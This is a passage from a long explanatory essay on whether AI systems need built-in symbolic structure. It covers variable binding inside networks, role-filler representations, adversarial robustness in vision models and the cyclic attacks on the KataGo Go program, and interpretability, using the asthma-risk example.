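| Up to 800 | About 12% | Answering with some digit or other |
| 1,200 to 14,000 | Up to 56% | Mostly answering with the number on the first or second line |
| 34,000 to 105,400 | Over 99.9% by the end | Following the chain of assignments |

The shortcut in the middle row worked surprisingly often because long chains tend to start near the top of the program. It also gives the right answer for the short program above. Someone who saw only the 56% score might have thought that the network could follow chains but sometimes made mistakes, when it wasn't following them at all.

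Wu and colleagues used patching to trace how the finished network finds its answer. They changed the number at the start of a chain, saved the resulting activity, and inserted it at different points while the network ran on the original program. When the number was not on the first line, it moved along the chain. If the first two lines of the example were swapped, it would move from "8" to the "b" in "q = b", then to the "q" in "z = q", and finally to the question. Different attention heads handled different steps, but one head took part in both the second and the third, which suggests that the network reuses a routine.

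They also found that the network stored values and names separately. Of the 256 main directions in which the network's activity varied, 10 were enough to identify the number and 26 to identify the variable's name. Swapping only the number directions between two programs changed the answer as predicted 92% of the time, and swapping only the name directions did so 87% of the time. Variable binding requires this separation because it lets the same name go with any value.

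The network kept its old shortcut after it suddenly started to generalise, although researchers had often pictured such networks discarding their earlier tricks. When the answer is on the first line, the finished network's earliest layers still send the number straight to the end of the program, as they did before it could follow chains. The chain-following mechanism is built on top of this shortcut and overrides it when it would give the wrong answer.

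A programmer who wrote an interpreter for this tiny language would not include a rule about the first line. The network's mixture gives the same answers as an interpreter on nearly all the test programs, but these came from the same generator as the training programs, and their chains also had at most four steps. The evidence for the chain mechanism was weaker on the longest chains. An interpreter could follow a chain of any length, but the network could hardly do so in this way, because later steps take place in later layers and it has only 12 layers.

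### Roles and fillers

Both mechanisms belong to one model and one task. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) asked more generally how a list of numbers can represent a structure such as a sentence.

Suppose a network represents each word by a number, with 1 for "cats" and 2 for "dogs", and represents a sentence by their sum. "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" then both come out as 3, leaving aside the verb, and the network has lost track of who is chasing whom. In 1990 Paul Smolensky, one of the paper's authors, had proposed a remedy. Each word, or *filler*, is multiplied by a list of numbers for its position, or *role*. If the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1), "cats chase dogs" becomes 1 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0, 1) = (1, 2), and "dogs chase cats" becomes (2, 1). The general formula is

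$$E = W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

where $f_i$ is the list of numbers for a filler, $r_i$ the list for its role, and $\otimes$ multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other. $W$ and $b$ stretch, rotate and shift the result, which is why the structure may be invisible to someone who looks at the raw numbers. Smolensky had meant this as a way to *design* networks. The new paper tests whether ordinary networks arrive at it by themselves.

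In the test, McCoy and colleagues guess which roles a network uses and fit the formula to its internal representations. Then they replace those representations with the formula's output and check whether the rest of the network still gives the right answers. For networks that reversed lists of letters, a formula in which each role was a letter's position counted from both ends worked at least 99.98% of the time. Counting positions only from the left worked badly, so the choice of roles matters. Similar formulas worked for copying and for a more complicated reordering, and they worked in transformers, recurrent networks and plain multilayer perceptrons.

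The researchers then tested GPT-OSS, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and grammar. When they used the formula to replace the model's representations of the input in every layer, average accuracy dropped by at most 2.4 percentage points on any task. The formula also let them edit those representations. Given "-2 + 3 * -4", they subtracted the part that represented 3 in its position and added the part for 8, which should have changed the model's answer from −14 to −34. Edits of this type worked 97.8% of the time. They could also move the word "polite" from the tourists to the economists in "The economists stopped the polite tourists", and the model then responded as if it had been given the edited sentence. Across 31 types of edit, the average success rate was 90.3%.

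These results are broader than Yang's or Wu's, but they also have limits. The researchers had to propose the roles themselves, and the best ones for GPT-OSS were specific to each task. A formula that works may contain more structure than the network does. The method describes the representations without explaining how the network computes them. McCoy and colleagues also studied how seven language models represent the full stop at the end of a complex sentence. That representation holds much of the information in the sentence, and word order described it much better than the grammatical roles that linguists might hope for.

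### Do learned symbols count for or against building them in?

These findings give some support to Fodor and Pylyshyn's followers. The networks that succeed at symbolic tasks turn out to contain something like variables, roles and pointers, even though networks were supposed to make symbols unnecessary. Yang and colleagues accept that their results can be seen as vindicating the old claim that some form of symbol processing is necessary, whether innate or learned. McCoy and colleagues likewise argue against "eliminativism", the view that the success of networks allows psychologists to drop symbols from their theories.

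The evidence that networks need such structure is weaker than the evidence that they have it. Switching off heads in Llama3-70B shows that this model depends on them, but not that every model would. The strongest support comes from the range of networks in which McCoy and colleagues found roles and fillers, because it would be odd for such different architectures to converge on a structure that served no purpose. However, the researchers looked for that structure in tasks chosen because people usually describe them with symbols.

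The findings also complicate the argument of Griffiths and colleagues, who reason that if networks without symbols can combine ideas, produce novel sentences and learn quickly, then people's ability to do so no longer shows that human thinking uses symbols. In their view, symbols may still describe the problem a mind has to solve, even if the mind solves it by other means. But if the networks can do these things because they have developed symbols inside, they don't show that these abilities are possible without symbols. Griffiths and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and say that the case for symbols in the mind now needs either new evidence or a better understanding of how networks work. Two of the five, McCoy and Webb, also co-wrote the studies that found symbol-like mechanisms inside language models.

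The results favour the empiricists on built-in structure. Nobody put a variable A into Llama3-70B, and Wu and colleagues watched variable binding develop in a network that began with random weights. So operations over variables, the third item on Marcus's list, don't have to be innate in a machine, as LeCun said in 2017. Yang and colleagues draw the same conclusion but point out that a transformer isn't a blank slate. Attention has a built-in way to compare items, and it separates what a head uses to find an item (the keys and queries) from what it retrieves (the values). This makes pointers easier to learn. But attention can't be the whole explanation, because McCoy and colleagues found roles and fillers in recurrent networks and multilayer perceptrons, which don't have it.

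A better nativist reply is that the training data already reflect the use of symbols. Language, mathematics and computer code all come from people who use symbols, and Wu's programs were purely symbolic. Griffiths and colleagues think such training is critical to the networks' abilities. The networks still learned from data, but it remains open whether a network could develop variables from, say, video of the physical world, or from as little experience as a child has. McCoy and colleagues allow that learning from so little might take some built-in disposition towards symbols.

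One can also argue that the networks haven't learned rules at all. A program of a few lines would complete every ABA pattern, while Llama3-70B gets one in twenty wrong. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) describes networks in general as having a "fractured understanding". He thinks they often learn real regularities, but in fragments that each work locally and don't match the natural variables of the subject. He treats language models as a special case and sets them aside, but Wu's network, with its leftover first-line shortcut, fits the description fairly well.

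McCoy and colleagues prefer a position between the extremes, which Smolensky called limitivism. It holds that networks come close to being symbol systems but never fully become them. Their best evidence came by accident from the full-stop experiment. They had trained a separate network to reconstruct a sentence from GPT-OSS's representation of the full stop, and in the model's middle layer it succeeded 71% of the time. When they gave it the representation produced by the formula instead, it succeeded 96% of the time, although it had never been trained on that version. Apparently the model's representation was a noisy copy of a cleaner symbolic structure. The noise might still help a network with the parts of language that don't follow strict rules.

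A system can make mistakes and still follow rules, just as people who slip up in long division still know how to divide. It matters more where the mistakes occur. Checking an answer twice would catch most random mistakes, but the failures on SCAN were concentrated on combinations missing from the training data, where a rule would be most useful.

A network with symbolic structure can still fail on unfamiliar combinations. McCoy and colleagues discuss networks that were trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as the subject and often made errors when it was the object. They explain how this could happen even in a network that uses roles and fillers, by comparing it to older programs that store a list of numbers for each word. In these programs, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" comes out close to "queen", so the lists have a systematic structure. But a word's list fits that structure only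 after training. If "queen" had never appeared in the training text, its list would be arbitrary, and the sum would be unlikely to come close to it. A large network might likewise have orderly representations of all the combinations in its training data and none for the rest. The researchers did show that their formula could predict representations of combinations they had left out when fitting it, but they had not left those combinations out of the networks' training. Finding out whether a network can handle unfamiliar combinations therefore still requires testing it on them.

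## Robustness, and whether built-in structure provides it

A network trained on sentences where "hedgehog" appears only as a subject can fail when the word appears as an object, even when nobody is trying to fool it. Deployed systems must also handle data that change over time and people who look for their mistakes. Marcus hopes that innate machinery will make AI more trustworthy in such conditions. Empiricists would rather rely on more varied data, larger networks and training on the failures themselves. Researchers have tried both approaches, mostly on images and the board game Go.

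### Robust to which changes?

Calling a system robust means little until someone says which changes it has to withstand. A photograph of a cat can get darker or blurrier and still show a cat, but if someone paints over the cat, the right answer changes too. Let $S(x)$ be the set of permitted versions of an input $x$, including $x$ itself, for which the right answer $y$ stays the same. A classifier $f$ is robust at $x$ if it gives that answer for every one of them:

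$$f(x') = y \quad \text{for every } x' \in S(x)$$

Its robust accuracy is the share of test inputs for which this holds. An input counts as wrong if the model misclassifies even one version of it, so this is a worst-case measure. If $S(x)$ contains only $x$, robust accuracy equals ordinary accuracy.

Robustness to distribution shift is usually measured by average accuracy rather than worst-case accuracy. When a hospital buys a new scanner, for example, no one chooses the images to fool the classifier, so the relevant measure is how often it classifies the new scanner's images correctly.

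For small worst-case changes, researchers often let every input value move by at most some amount $\varepsilon$:

$$S(x) = \{\, x' : |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \ \text{for every } i \,\}$$

An adversarial example is an input chosen to make a system err. The best-studied way to make one is to change the pixels of an image slightly. On ImageNet, the usual limit on the change to each pixel value is 4/255, or four steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, which people hardly notice.

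An opponent in a game can make any legal move, not just small changes, and can study the system and try again after a failure. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, therefore use three other standards. A robust program shouldn't make game-losing blunders that a person would avoid, training an opponent to beat it should take a lot of computation, and it should be able to overcome its weaknesses when given more computing time per move.

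### Why many small changes add up

Suppose a classifier multiplies each of 10,000 input values by a weight, adds up the results, and answers "cat" if the total is positive. The weights average 0.1 in size, and some are negative. An attacker raises every input with a positive weight by 0.01 and lowers every input with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change adds only about 0.001 to the score, but they all push in the same direction:

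$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = 0.01 \times 10{,}000 \times 0.1 = 10$$

If every weight has a magnitude of 0.1 and the inputs vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.5, the score has a standard deviation of 5. If the scores are also normally distributed around zero, shifting each one by 10 toward the opposite class would reverse about 95% of the classifier's decisions.

Random noise of the same size barely changes the score. About half of the random changes raise it and half lower it, so they mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.1. The attack moves the score 100 times as far, a factor equal to the square root of the number of inputs. A classifier can therefore pass every test with random noise and still be easy to fool.

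Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed this explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2015). In their best-known example, a network classified a photograph as a panda with 58% confidence. After a change of at most 0.007 to each input value, it classified the photograph as a gibbon with 99% confidence. Deep networks aren't linear overall. But Freeborn points out that a network built from the common units that turn negative totals into zero is linear within each of many regions of its input space, so the calculation works over short distances. An attacker can find the right direction for each pixel with the same backward calculation that training uses for weights.

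The classifier would be just as easy to fool if a designer had written the same 10,000 weights by hand, because this calculation doesn't depend on where the weights came from. Built-in structure can help only if it makes the score depend less on the combined effect of many faint signals.

### Texture and shape

Shortcut learning is one of the two main explanations for why networks rely on fragile signals. If the training data allow a shortcut, nothing in ordinary training discourages the network from using it.

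*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, 2019) tested people and networks on pictures whose shape and texture conflict, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 96% of the time. For ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, the figure was 22%. Fur or skin is often enough to identify the animal in an ordinary photograph, so the network could do well on ImageNet without learning much about outlines.

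Geirhos and colleagues then repainted the ImageNet pictures in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated what the object was. After training on these, the same architecture classified pictures by shape 81% of the time. Training on the repainted and original pictures together also made it more robust to many distortions that were not in the training data.

Convolution's focus on nearby pixels may make texture easy to learn, but the second experiment shows that it doesn't force a network to rely on texture. A nativist could still say that a learner with a built-in idea of an object would have avoided the shortcut from the start. The researchers fixed the problem by changing the training data, as an empiricist would recommend, but they had to know which shortcut to remove. Repainting the images built in structure in the same sense that training on shifted copies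 of a photograph does.

Scale can reduce the bias without any such diagnosis. In *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023), Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues report that a very large transformer chose the shape 87% of the time after training on billions of ordinary images.

Broader data can also help with distribution shift. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained a system called CLIP on 400 million pictures with captions from the internet. They compared it with a ResNet that had learned from ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures and had the same accuracy on ImageNet's own test:

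| Test pictures | ResNet | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| New photographs, collected in the same way | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| Household objects in unusual positions and places | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| Sketches | 25.2% | 60.2% |
| Paintings, toys and other renditions | 37.7% | 88.9% |

These are large gains, and no one had to build in a notion of shape or object to get them. But the internet is full of sketches and paintings, which probably made much of the test material more familiar to CLIP than to the ResNet. Broad data protect a network by making fewer things unfamiliar, so they don't help with a new scanner whose images aren't on the internet yet. They also do little against worst-case changes. *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* (Mao, Geng and colleagues, 2022) found that tiny deliberate changes to a picture still made most of CLIP's answers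 wrong.

### Patterns that people don't see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed the other main explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argue that networks use patterns that really do predict the right answer but that people can't see. If $f(x)$ is the strength of a pattern in a picture and $y$ is +1 or −1 depending on the right answer, the pattern is useful when the first of these averages is positive, and robustly useful when the second is positive too:

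$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y f(x)\,\big] \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{x' \in S(x)} y f(x')\Big]$$

Some patterns help a network classify natural pictures but are not robustly useful, because an attacker can reverse them with a change too small to notice.

To show that such patterns exist, the researchers used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. They took each training picture, say of a dog, picked a category at random, perhaps "cat", and changed the picture very slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat. They then labelled it "cat". The resulting pictures looked mislabelled to a person, because only the tiny changes connected them with their labels. The researchers trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on normal pictures with correct labels.

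The new network got 63% right, where guessing would give 10%. It must have learned something about cats from pictures with no visible cats, so the tiny changes must have contained patterns that real pictures of cats also contain. In a harder version, the researchers labelled every picture with the next category on the list, so that all dogs became "frogs". Everything a person can see in the pictures then consistently pointed to the wrong answer, but the new network still got 44% right.

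This also explains why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another, since both may have learned the same invisible patterns. But it doesn't explain every adversarial example. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) made some that didn't transfer between networks and from which a new network couldn't learn anything useful about the categories.

The two explanations have different implications for whether more data would help. A texture shortcut fails on new, unaltered pictures such as sketches, so adding sketches to the training set can remove it. But the patterns that Ilyas and colleagues describe keep predicting correctly until someone tampers with them, so training on more photographs would give a network no reason to stop using them. This weakens the empiricist view that scale alone will bring robustness. It gives nativists some support, because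 a preference for patterns that people can see has to come from something other than the labels. However, that preference can come from the training objective and doesn't require built-in concepts.

### Training on attacks

Adversarial training changes the objective in just this way. Ordinary training lowers the average error $L$ on the training examples, while adversarial training lowers the error on the worst permitted version of each:

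$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[\, \max_{x' \in S(x)} L(\theta;\, x', y) \Big]$$

The designers attack the current network, adjust its weights $\theta$ to reduce its error on the attacked pictures, and repeat. Finding the exact maximum error would take too long, so they approximate it in a few steps, each of which needs a backward calculation. With three steps per picture, training takes about four times as much computation as usual.

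Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, reviewed 186 adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard whose newest entries date from 2024. An ordinary network gets almost nothing right under attacks of this strength. The best robust ones do much better:

| Test and limit on changes | Most robust network, unaltered pictures | Same network, under attack | Average cost of adversarial training |
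|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 8.5 points |

The last column gives the average loss of accuracy on unaltered pictures, compared with an ordinary network of the same architecture. It excludes networks that Bunzel could compare only with a related architecture. In at least one of those excluded comparisons, the network was scored on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, and the baseline on the easier CIFAR-10. The remaining comparisons are also rough, because the ordinary networks' scores come from publications that used different training methods.

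If Ilyas and colleagues are right, robust networks should be less accurate on unaltered pictures, because they have to ignore fragile patterns that contain useful information. This loss of accuracy has shrunk over time. On ImageNet, robust networks published in 2019 averaged 63% accuracy on unaltered pictures, and those published in 2024 averaged 77%. The best ordinary network in Bunzel's comparison gets 91%.

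More computation alone seems unlikely to close the remaining gap. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) measured how robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 grows with network size and the amount of data. Their curves rise slowly and level off at about 90%, and they consider it impractical to get far beyond current results by scaling. They estimate that people would also level off near 90%, because some attacks change these tiny pictures so much that the original label no longer fits. The definition of $S(x)$ assumed that this couldn't happen.

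Protecting a network against some image changes can also make it worse at handling others. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), Yin and colleagues found that adversarial training improved performance on noisy and blurred images but worsened it on foggy and low-contrast ones. Adversarial training also doesn't necessarily make a network categorize images as people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reached this conclusion using test images generated from four robust ImageNet networks, two convolutional and two transformer-based, and also evaluated 17 other robust networks.

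### Proofs of robustness

A network that is highly accurate under known attacks may still fail under a better one. Certified robustness rules this out for a given input by proving that no change within a set limit can alter the answer. The proof is easy for the linear classifier above. If its score is more than 10 away from zero, changes of up to 0.01 per input can't reverse the decision.

One can calculate the range of values that each unit in a network could take. The unit from the opening example had inputs 2 and 1, weights 0.5 and −1, and a bias of 0.3, so it produced 0.3. If each input may vary by up to 0.1, the total can vary by up to 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.15, and the output stays between 0.15 and 0.45. These ranges become the inputs to the next layer, and so on up to the network's answer. However, the calculation allows every unit to have its worst value at once, even when no single picture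 could produce all those values. After many layers, the ranges are usually too wide to prove anything unless the designers have trained the network to keep them narrow.

Randomised smoothing works with networks of any size. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add random noise to many copies of a picture, classify all of them, and take the most common answer. A small change to the original picture hardly affects the mix of noisy copies, so it can't overturn a clear majority. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the winning label gets a share $p$ of the copies, the answer can't change within a distance of

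$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, and distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With $\sigma = 0.5$, a label that is assigned to 84% of the copies is safe up to a distance of about 0.5, and one assigned to 99% is safe up to about 1.16. The true share must be estimated from a sample, so a small chance of error remains.

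For 49% of the ImageNet test pictures, Cohen and colleagues could prove that the answer was right and safe up to a distance of 0.5. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues raised this to 71% in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) by joining two networks that others had already trained, one to remove the noise and one to classify the picture. The improvement came from large general-purpose networks, without any new knowledge about objects.

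A distance of 0.5 is very small, however. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so an attacker who spreads the change evenly can move each one by only 0.0013, about a third of a brightness step. Changing every value by 4/255, as the usual ImageNet attacks are allowed to, gives a distance of about 6. The proof also doesn't cover fog, a new camera angle or any other change outside the set. A certificate requires someone to specify in advance exactly what may change, which nobody can do for most real settings.

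### What a built-in symmetry protects

Built-in symmetry provides a certificate too, and the designers don't need to calculate it for each picture. Suppose a network is exactly equivariant to rotation and its last step ignores orientation. Its answer then satisfies

$$f(Rx) = f(x)$$

for every rotation $R$. If the network classifies a picture correctly, it does so at every angle. With pixels, this works perfectly only for quarter turns, since other rotations require new pixel values.

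The equation gives no protection against anything else. If adding a small pattern $\delta$ to the picture causes a mistake, the network makes the same mistake on the rotated version, $R(x + \delta)$. An attacker who has found one adversarial example can therefore rotate it to produce others.

A symmetry can make other attacks easier. A linear classifier whose score stays the same however a picture shifts around a grid with edges that wrap around must give every pixel the same weight. If that weight is 0.1 and the picture has 10,000 pixels, brightening every pixel by 0.01 adds 10 to the score. *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (2021) proves a related result for some simple networks and reports that shift-invariance also made realistic networks less robust to small changes in their inputs.

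Ordinary convolutional networks are not fully invariant to shifts in an image. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, found that moving a picture by a single pixel could change a network's answer. Each convolution applies the same operation at every position, but most such networks also have layers that keep only some positions, so a small shift can change the pattern that later layers receive.

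Nativists might reply that symmetry is too general and robust vision needs structure made specifically for seeing. Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) tried something like this in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness to Image Perturbations*. They replaced a network's first layers with fixed filters modelled on the part of the primate brain that first processes images, and added random noise like that of nerve cells. The networks resisted very small attacks considerably better but lost some accuracy on unaltered pictures. This is evidence that built-in structure can help against changes it wasn't designed for. But part of the benefit came from the noise, and the attacks were weaker than those in Bunzel's comparison.

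### How a weak player beats a superhuman one

Go is a fairer test for both sides. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, has the rules and a tree search built in, like AlphaZero, and learned to play well from games against itself. On average, it plays far better than any human. 천 (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, reported that on 19 July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top player, became the first person to beat it in an official game. He had a two-stone head start.

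Tseng and colleagues expected robustness to be especially easy to achieve in Go. An opponent has a limited number of legal moves, and since only winning counts, playing well and playing safely shouldn't conflict.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary, a program that beat KataGo in 97% of games. It played against a copy of KataGo that had stopped learning. The adversary could query KataGo's network for an assessment of any position but had no access to the network's weights. It never became good at Go, and amateurs beat it easily.

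The adversary wins with what the researchers call a cyclic attack. It first forms a group of stones that KataGo surrounds with a ring of its own, and then it surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo has many chances to save the ring, but it predicts with high confidence that the ring is safe until the adversary captures it. According to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, amateurs can copy the strategy, and it also works against other superhuman programs. Kellin Pelrine, a strong player on the research team, studied the adversary's games and then beat KataGo without computer help. *Human games*, a collection of such matches, includes one in which KataGo used 100,000 visits, or search steps, per move. Tseng and colleagues estimate that 64 visits are enough for superhuman play.

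The tree search applies the rules perfectly, but it can still miss the danger because it relies on the learned network to select promising moves and to evaluate the positions where the search stops. If the network rates the ring as safe, the search is unlikely to explore the moves that would save it. *Adversarial policies in Go* lists positions in which KataGo still missed the right move after a billion visits.

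### Three defences

KataGo's developer, David Wu, began adding cyclic positions to the program's training in December 2022, at first in 0.08% of its practice games and later in a few tenths of a percent. The improved KataGo defended well against the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues then trained new adversaries against it and against two other defences:

| Defence | New adversary's wins | KataGo-style program's visits per move |
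|---|---|---|
| Cyclic positions in training, December 2023 version | 65% | 4,096 |
| The same, with more positions, May 2024 version | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 81% | 512 |
| The same nine rounds, different adversary | 42% | 65,536 |
| Transformer instead of convolutional network | 78% | 65,536 |

The defences did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board* reports that more search helped the December 2023 version, which lost only 27% of games to the same adversary at 65,536 visits. After the nine rounds, the adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won just 4% at 4,096 visits. But that adversary took less than 5% as much computation as the defended program.

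Nearly all the new attacks used rings again, with differences that hardly matter to a person. One adversary instead used a "gift attack", in which KataGo needlessly lets it capture two stones and then can't capture back because Go forbids repeating an earlier position. KataGo's network receives an input that marks moves forbidden by this rule, and it played under the rule throughout training. Giving a network the right information therefore doesn't ensure that it uses it when it matters. The gift attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, though it worked less well against deeper search.

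Wu had suggested that convolution, a form of built-in structure, leads a network to judge whether a group is safe by a local method that fails on large groups. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training the first transformer to play Go at a professional level, and it was vulnerable to attack too. At 512 visits, it lost 2.5% of games even to the original adversary, which had never trained against it. Convolution therefore can't be the only cause of the vulnerability. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, since a program that plays only copies of itself may never face an opponent that tries such an attack.

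A later experiment suggests that architecture still makes some difference. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues trained two networks on the same million human games. One was purely convolutional, and the other mixed convolutional layers with transformer layers, which can connect distant parts of the board directly. Starting from 24 positions with rings, they played 720 games with each network against the original adversary. The convolutional network lost 70% of its games and the mixed one lost 24%, so the network with the weaker assumption of locality was more robust here. But Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against it, and Tseng's defended programs had also looked safe until someone trained new adversaries against them. KataGo has since moved to transformers, which AI Sensei, a Go analysis service, credits with fewer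 misreadings in complicated fights. That is an improvement in ordinary play, and it does not show how the new networks would do against an adversary trained to beat them.

If self-play is the problem, training against a varied population of opponents might help. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares such methods in another two-player game. Programs trained this way were harder to exploit than those trained without an opponent, but a newly trained exploiter still learned to beat each one more than half the time.

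The same thing happened outside games. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used a learning program to attack a network that works out which errors have occurred in a quantum computer. The network's architecture has the links between measurements built in. Adversarial training cut successful attacks at the weakest point from 36,610 to 1,339 and lowered normal accuracy from about 96% to 94.5%. A new attacker then found a different weak point. Determined people can also still get around the safeguards on large language models.

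The evidence from Go doesn't strongly support either side of the debate. KataGo had the exact rules, a powerful search and far more practice than any human, yet it misjudged a shape that a beginner can learn to recognise from one explanation. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computation, so training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a program robust. In their nine rounds, though, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them.

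A nativist can answer that KataGo lacked the right structure. A programmer can write a short routine that finds every stone in a connected group of any shape. A program that reasoned explicitly about such groups might not misjudge a ring. That is plausible, but designers would have to know which routines to write. Wu had found before the adversary appeared that Go programs often misjudged rings, yet KataGo's training began to include such positions only after the adversary exploited them. A routine for rings also would not have stopped the gift attack.

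## What it means to explain a network, and whether explanation is needed

A hostile opponent revealed how badly KataGo misjudges rings. Someone who understood the network might have found the fault sooner, but it isn't obvious what that understanding would involve. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers kept calling models interpretable without saying what they meant. Lipton distinguished transparency, which means that people understand how a model works, from post-hoc (after-the-fact) explanation, which gives people useful information about a model's answers without necessarily showing how it reached them.

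### What would count as success

The strictest kind of transparency is *simulatability*, which means that a person can take an input and the model's weights and work through every step to the answer in a reasonable time. A person can easily do this for the two-input unit from the opening example. For GPT-3, using each of its 175 billion weights just once, at one per second, would take about 5,500 years. Researchers can measure simulatability directly for small models. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) asked people multiple-choice questions about a formula's output and counted the right answers.

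*Decomposability* requires only that each part of a model makes sense by itself, including its inputs, its weights and the steps of its calculation. The same researchers tested this by asking people how a formula would behave as one of its variables changed. But Lipton warns that the apparent meaning of a part can depend on what else is in the model, and uses flu vaccination as an example. Here are some invented numbers:

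| | Vaccinated people who catch flu | Unvaccinated people who catch flu |
|---|---|---|
| Younger | 4 of 200 (2%) | 32 of 800 (4%) |
| Older | 80 of 800 (10%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Everyone | 84 of 1,000 (8.4%) | 72 of 1,000 (7.2%) |

Vaccination halves the risk in both age groups. A linear model that doesn't include age would still give vaccination a positive weight, as if it caused flu, because older people get vaccinated more often and also get flu more often. Anyone can read that weight, and it is easy to draw the wrong conclusion from it.

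Other explanations concern a single decision. In *The AI/ML Wars* (2022), the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo imagines a student whom a model rates as not ready for graduate school. The student is told that a higher test score would have changed the result. This explanation succeeds if raising the score really would change the model's answer; satisfying the student is not enough. Lipton describes a system in which one model chose moves in a game and another learned to imitate human players' comments. The comments could sound sensible whatever the real reason for a move. A contributor to *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023) makes the same point about language models that explain themselves, since nothing guarantees that the explanation matches the mechanism.

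The most ambitious aim is to reconstruct the algorithm that a trained network runs. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the subject of the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), now attempt this. The aim is not on Lipton's list, where the third kind of transparency, *algorithmic transparency*, concerns the training procedure, such as a proof that training a linear model always reaches the same solution. A reconstruction succeeds if it correctly predicts how the network will respond to new inputs and to changes in its internal activity. The account of variables in Llama3-70B met part of this standard, because inserting activity pushed the model towards the predicted answers, but it covered only one kind of puzzle.

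Explaining KataGo's individual decisions would have been little use until someone had found a position with a ring of stones to ask about. Reconstructing how the network judges whether stones are safe might have revealed in advance that it misjudges these rings.

### The asthma rule

The standard example of people finding a fault by reading a model is a project from the mid-1990s. Rich Caruana, a computer scientist now at Microsoft Research, worked with a team that trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, as about 10% do. The team planned for high-risk patients to be admitted to hospital and low-risk patients to be treated at home. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) recalls that a neural network was the most accurate model, and that a less accurate model made of readable rules learned that a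 history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia.

Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor for pneumonia, so the team asked them about the rule. They thought the pattern was probably real. Patients with asthma tend to notice breathing trouble early and seek help sooner. Hospitals then treat them as high-risk, often in intensive care, and this works so well that they die at a lower rate than other patients. If hospitals used a model's low-risk predictions to send these patients home, the patients would lose the treatment that keeps their death rate low.

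The hospital records contain information about one quantity, while the decision depends on another:

$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma, usual care}) \qquad\qquad P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma, treated at home})$$

Suppose the first is 5% and the second is 20%. A network that predicts 5% for patients with asthma is right about both the training records and the held-back test records, because the patients in both received the same intensive care. More test records from the same hospitals would only confirm the prediction. Correcting the network to rate asthma as dangerous would worsen its test score.

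The team decided that the network was too risky to use. Caruana (2017) said in a talk that August that they had used logistic regression instead, a simple model that gives each input a weight. Nobody had found the asthma pattern in the network itself. The team inferred that the network must have learned it too, because it was more accurate and had been trained on the same data. That is very likely but not certain.

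Reading the rules hadn't revealed everything, either. Years later, Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), returned to the pneumonia data with a generalised additive model. In its basic form, such a model computes a score by adding up separate contributions:

$$\text{score} = b + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_n(x_n)$$

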